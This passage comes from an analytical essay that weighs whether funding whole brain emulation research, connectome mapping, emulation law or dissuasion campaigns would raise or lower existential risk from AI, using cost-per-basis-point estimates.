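The memo also estimates that \$100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days, which the author calls negligible. But the grant's benefit is even smaller if, as before, we assume that each year AGI comes forward adds one percentage point to existential risk. Then 0.8 days adds about 0.2 basis points, roughly seven times the 0.03 that the grant removes. Even the memo's low estimate of 0.2 days would add nearly twice as much risk as the grant removes.

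The benefit outweighs the harm only if a year's acceleration adds less than about 0.14 percentage points. Someone who thinks the date of AGI doesn't affect its safety can ignore $s$. Most people who would fund emulation for safety reasons can't ignore it, because they fear AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

The comparison also depends on the size of the grant. The benefits below are the memo's, and the last column adds the assumption of one point per year:

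| Grant | Months saved | Benefit in basis points | Benefit per \$1 billion | Harm in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 million | 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| \$100 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| \$1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 |

According to the memo, a \$10 million grant might be good enough to fund, but a \$1 billion grant clearly isn't. The larger grant costs a hundred times as much and saves only about three times as much time. This makes sense if a small grant can pay for the few things that would otherwise hold everybody up, such as a missing dataset, while a huge one also pays for years of work that AI would soon redo.

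The advantage of small grants may be exaggerated. With AGI five years away and others spending \$250 million, an extra \$10 million is 4% of the total. If it saved time in proportion to its share, as in the previous table, it would save 0.04 months instead of 0.15 and buy 0.4 basis points per billion dollars, hardly better than the \$100 million grant. To do clearly better, a small funder has to pick unusually good projects and avoid the ones most useful to AI developers.

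### Which technology to hurry

Hanson favours developing emulations sooner. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* he gives most weight to two of seven considerations. One is that richer, more capable civilisations seem harder to destroy, and emulations would make us richer sooner and could survive a biological disaster. The other, which he thinks is stronger, is that civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a seizure of power while emulations were taking over the economy. Like Eckersley and Sandberg, he thinks this transition would be gentlest if computing power were the last required technology to arrive. He thinks it would be most disruptive if good models of brain cells were last.

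So he would most like to speed up cell modelling, then scanning, and would weakly prefer to delay progress in computers. He gives less weight to AI risk because he doubts that a single machine would suddenly take over the world. He also argues that the absence of visible alien civilisations should make us more worried about disasters that leave the universe empty, but that it is little evidence about AI risk, because an AI could presumably go on to fill the universe itself.

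People worried about spillover would choose nearly the reverse of this ranking. A cell model good enough for a working emulation includes update rules, and Byrnes, who defends brain mapping, fears the discovery of those rules more than anything a map could reveal. Hanson's advice is reasonable if the main danger is a sudden emulation economy, but bad if the main danger is AI that learns as well as a human cortex. AI progress since he wrote has made the second danger more urgent.

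### Paying only for maps

A funder could avoid some of the danger by paying only for wiring maps. The value of the maps depends on whether knowing how the brain produces drives such as compassion would help someone build safer AI. Nobody would have to finish an emulation for the maps to be useful, so the 1% no longer applies.

Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a mouse connectome, once projected to cost \$1 billion, could soon cost nearer \$30 million, less than a third of Schons's estimate. If maps helped AI as much per dollar as other neuroscience does, spending \$30 million on one would bring AGI forward by about a quarter of a day. This would add 0.06 basis points of existential risk, assuming each year of acceleration adds one percentage point. To offset that, the map would need about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering existential risk by 0.6 percentage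 points, which seems possible. If Byrnes is right that maps reveal little about learning, the map would speed up AI less and have less risk to offset.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a LessWrong post, reports that researchers' ability to map brains is also advancing faster than their ability to record brain activity. This gap hinders emulation but is a modest advantage for safety, because a map without recordings is harder to turn into a working model.

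Timing is a greater problem for this option. A mouse map might take five years, and somebody would then have to find the relevant circuits, work out what they do and persuade AI developers to use the result. If AGI is five years away, the map will probably be too late.

Public funding for brain mapping is unreliable. In 2025 several connectome teams lost federal grants when the US government cut Harvard's funding, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard set aside \$250 million for all its affected research, but planned to replace at most 80% of the lost grants, and only through June 2026. The US National Institutes of Health still has a mapping programme, expected to last ten years, and its call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, has another deadline in February 2027. A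 donor could do more by keeping a good team together between grants than by paying for work the government would have funded anyway.

### Talking people out of it

If \$100 million of emulation research does 0.2 basis points of harm and 0.03 of good, preventing it avoids a net 0.17 basis points of harm. A \$1 million campaign with a one in ten chance of success would then avoid an expected 17 basis points per billion dollars, far more than any grant in the table.

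But that figure depends on the money not going to other neuroscience, which the memo treats as equally useful to AI. If a donor dissuaded from funding emulation gives the same money to a laboratory studying memory, the campaign achieves nothing. It works only if emulation research is especially dangerous, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, or if the money leaves neuroscience.

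A campaign would also persuade the wrong people. Researchers who took up emulation because they worry about AI might well stop, but a company that wants to build AI from the brain's algorithms has no reason to. One such company, Flourish, has raised many times what the whole emulation field spends in a year.

Discouraging particular projects would be more useful. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes guesses that a project described only as emulation research would do net harm, but he holds that view weakly and would want to ask follow-up questions. A funder could ask whether the project studies how the cortex learns, what an AI company could do with the results if the money ran out halfway, and whether the team is willing to keep anything unpublished.

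### Law before the first scan

Preparing laws for digital people adds nothing to AI capabilities, and much of the work is useful whichever technology comes first. Bradley and Saad argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Rules about copying, deletion and secret computers could apply to both emulations and AI, so $p$ is the chance that any such minds exist.

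80,000 Hours is "reasonably confident" that research on governing emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall. It cites a 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues, who thought one of the two biggest uncertainties about emulation was whether the culture around it would become cooperative or competitive. If they were right, early work on institutions might have an unusually large effect, though it is hard to tell in advance which institutions would help.

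In 1994, Hanson told reformers to prepare people to accept emulations, to promote a society in which humans and emulations mix, and to build institutions that let everybody gain. He wanted people to be able to trade part of their future wages for shares in a fund, and complained that tax laws encouraged them to put too much wealth into housing. He also wanted the law to allow lending to whole clans, which would make loans cheaper but might let a lender threaten a million people over one person's debt.

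Hanson's advice to individuals is mostly about their own prospects. He suggests that people hoping to found a large clan ask how much they value life when it is hard and strange, whether they learn new skills quickly, and whether they get along with people like themselves. He thinks everyone else should get used to leaving rich descendants who matter less and less. He says his financial advice, to diversify and save, also applies if AI comes first.

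Oesterheld's 2016 summary of the policy-relevant information in Hanson's book covers regulation, who would become an emulation and what emulations would value. He thinks most arguments about their values should barely change anyone's mind, so laws that assume emulations will be peaceful or callous would be unwise. Requiring consent to copying, or letting inspectors look for abuse, makes sense on either assumption. He also notes that engineers might be able to make emulations especially thoughtful and friendly. Lawmakers may therefore influence emulations' values more by regulating such changes than by trying to predict how the economy will select them.

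Laws can also come too early. If emulations are fifty years away, later lawmakers will know far more and may ignore whatever people write now. The most urgent rules are those for the first human scans, because a volunteer can't renegotiate her consent after the scan has destroyed her brain.

### Does neglect make it worth studying?

The survey estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* adds that in such a small community one person's presence or absence can change the field's direction. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about \$0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. The memo's author found no source for that figure, and Claude suggested \$2–4 billion, depending on what counts as basic.

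Being early to the field may not be enough reason to work on emulation if it is unlikely to matter. The usual argument for doing so is that the first people in a field do the most valuable work. If progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, one more researcher adds ten times as much in a field of 500 as in a field of 5,000. That would make up for emulation being ten times less likely to matter than AI, but not a hundred times less likely, which may well be the case if emulation has a 1% chance of mattering.

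Another problem with the argument is that most of the 500 people are trying to make emulation possible, and adding to their number speeds up a technology that may do net harm. If the work is harmful, the fact that few people do it is not a reason to join them.

The question of whether to support emulation is even more neglected. 80,000 Hours says that better answers to it could be extremely valuable and that it knows of nobody working on it full time. For example, suppose a funder thinks a \$100 million grant is equally likely to lower existential risk by 0.2 basis points or raise it by 0.2, so its expected effect is zero. She could first pay \$1 million for a study that has a 60% chance of correctly identifying which effect the grant would have. If she makes the grant only when the study is favourable, she lowers existential risk by 0.02 basis points on average. Her expected spending is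 \$51 million, so the reduction is about 0.4 basis points per billion dollars, slightly more than the memo's estimate for giving the \$100 million without a study.

A better study would be worth much more, and one that was always right would buy about 2 basis points per billion dollars. Useful subjects include how much a partial emulation would help an AI developer, which early experiments would still matter after AGI, and whether a treaty to halt AI could allow emulation. But a study is valuable only if its answer could change what somebody does, so a funder who would never fund emulation doesn't need one.

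In 2022, 80,000 Hours called emulation a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation* entry. The organisation now lists work on emulation as "sometimes recommended", and says it would love to see more people work on the problem but that many could do more good in one of its top priority areas. That seems sensible for most people, since the few questions worth studying would not keep many researchers busy for long.

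### Leaving AI risk to faster minds

Some people hope that emulations could take over the work of dealing with AI risk. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson reasons that if nobody can prove in advance that an AI is safe, people will have to control it while it runs, which is easier if they are numerous and fast compared with the AI. Emulations could be both, so developing them sooner might do more for safety than working on AI directly.

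If 1,000 researchers worked on AI safety for the next ten years, they would do 10,000 researcher-years of work. In Hanson's economy, 1,000 copied experts running at 1,000 times human speed could do the same amount in less than four days. At the memo's prices, \$7 billion a year would pay for twenty emulations, which would need a century even at five times human speed. Leaving the problem to emulations is therefore a good idea only if they arrive early and are cheap.

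They would also have to finish before emulated AI developers built AGI. If emulation has only a 10% chance of coming before AGI, a donor who puts everything into emulation does nothing to help in the other 90% of cases.

The argument does help altruists divide up the work. If cheap emulations come first, today's AI safety research will be tiny compared with what copied researchers can do, so most of its value lies in futures where AI comes first. People working on AI safety should therefore mostly plan for those futures. Anyone who wants to prepare for emulations coming first should work on whom to scan, how to test the emulations and who may copy them, because people have to settle those questions before any emulations exist to help.
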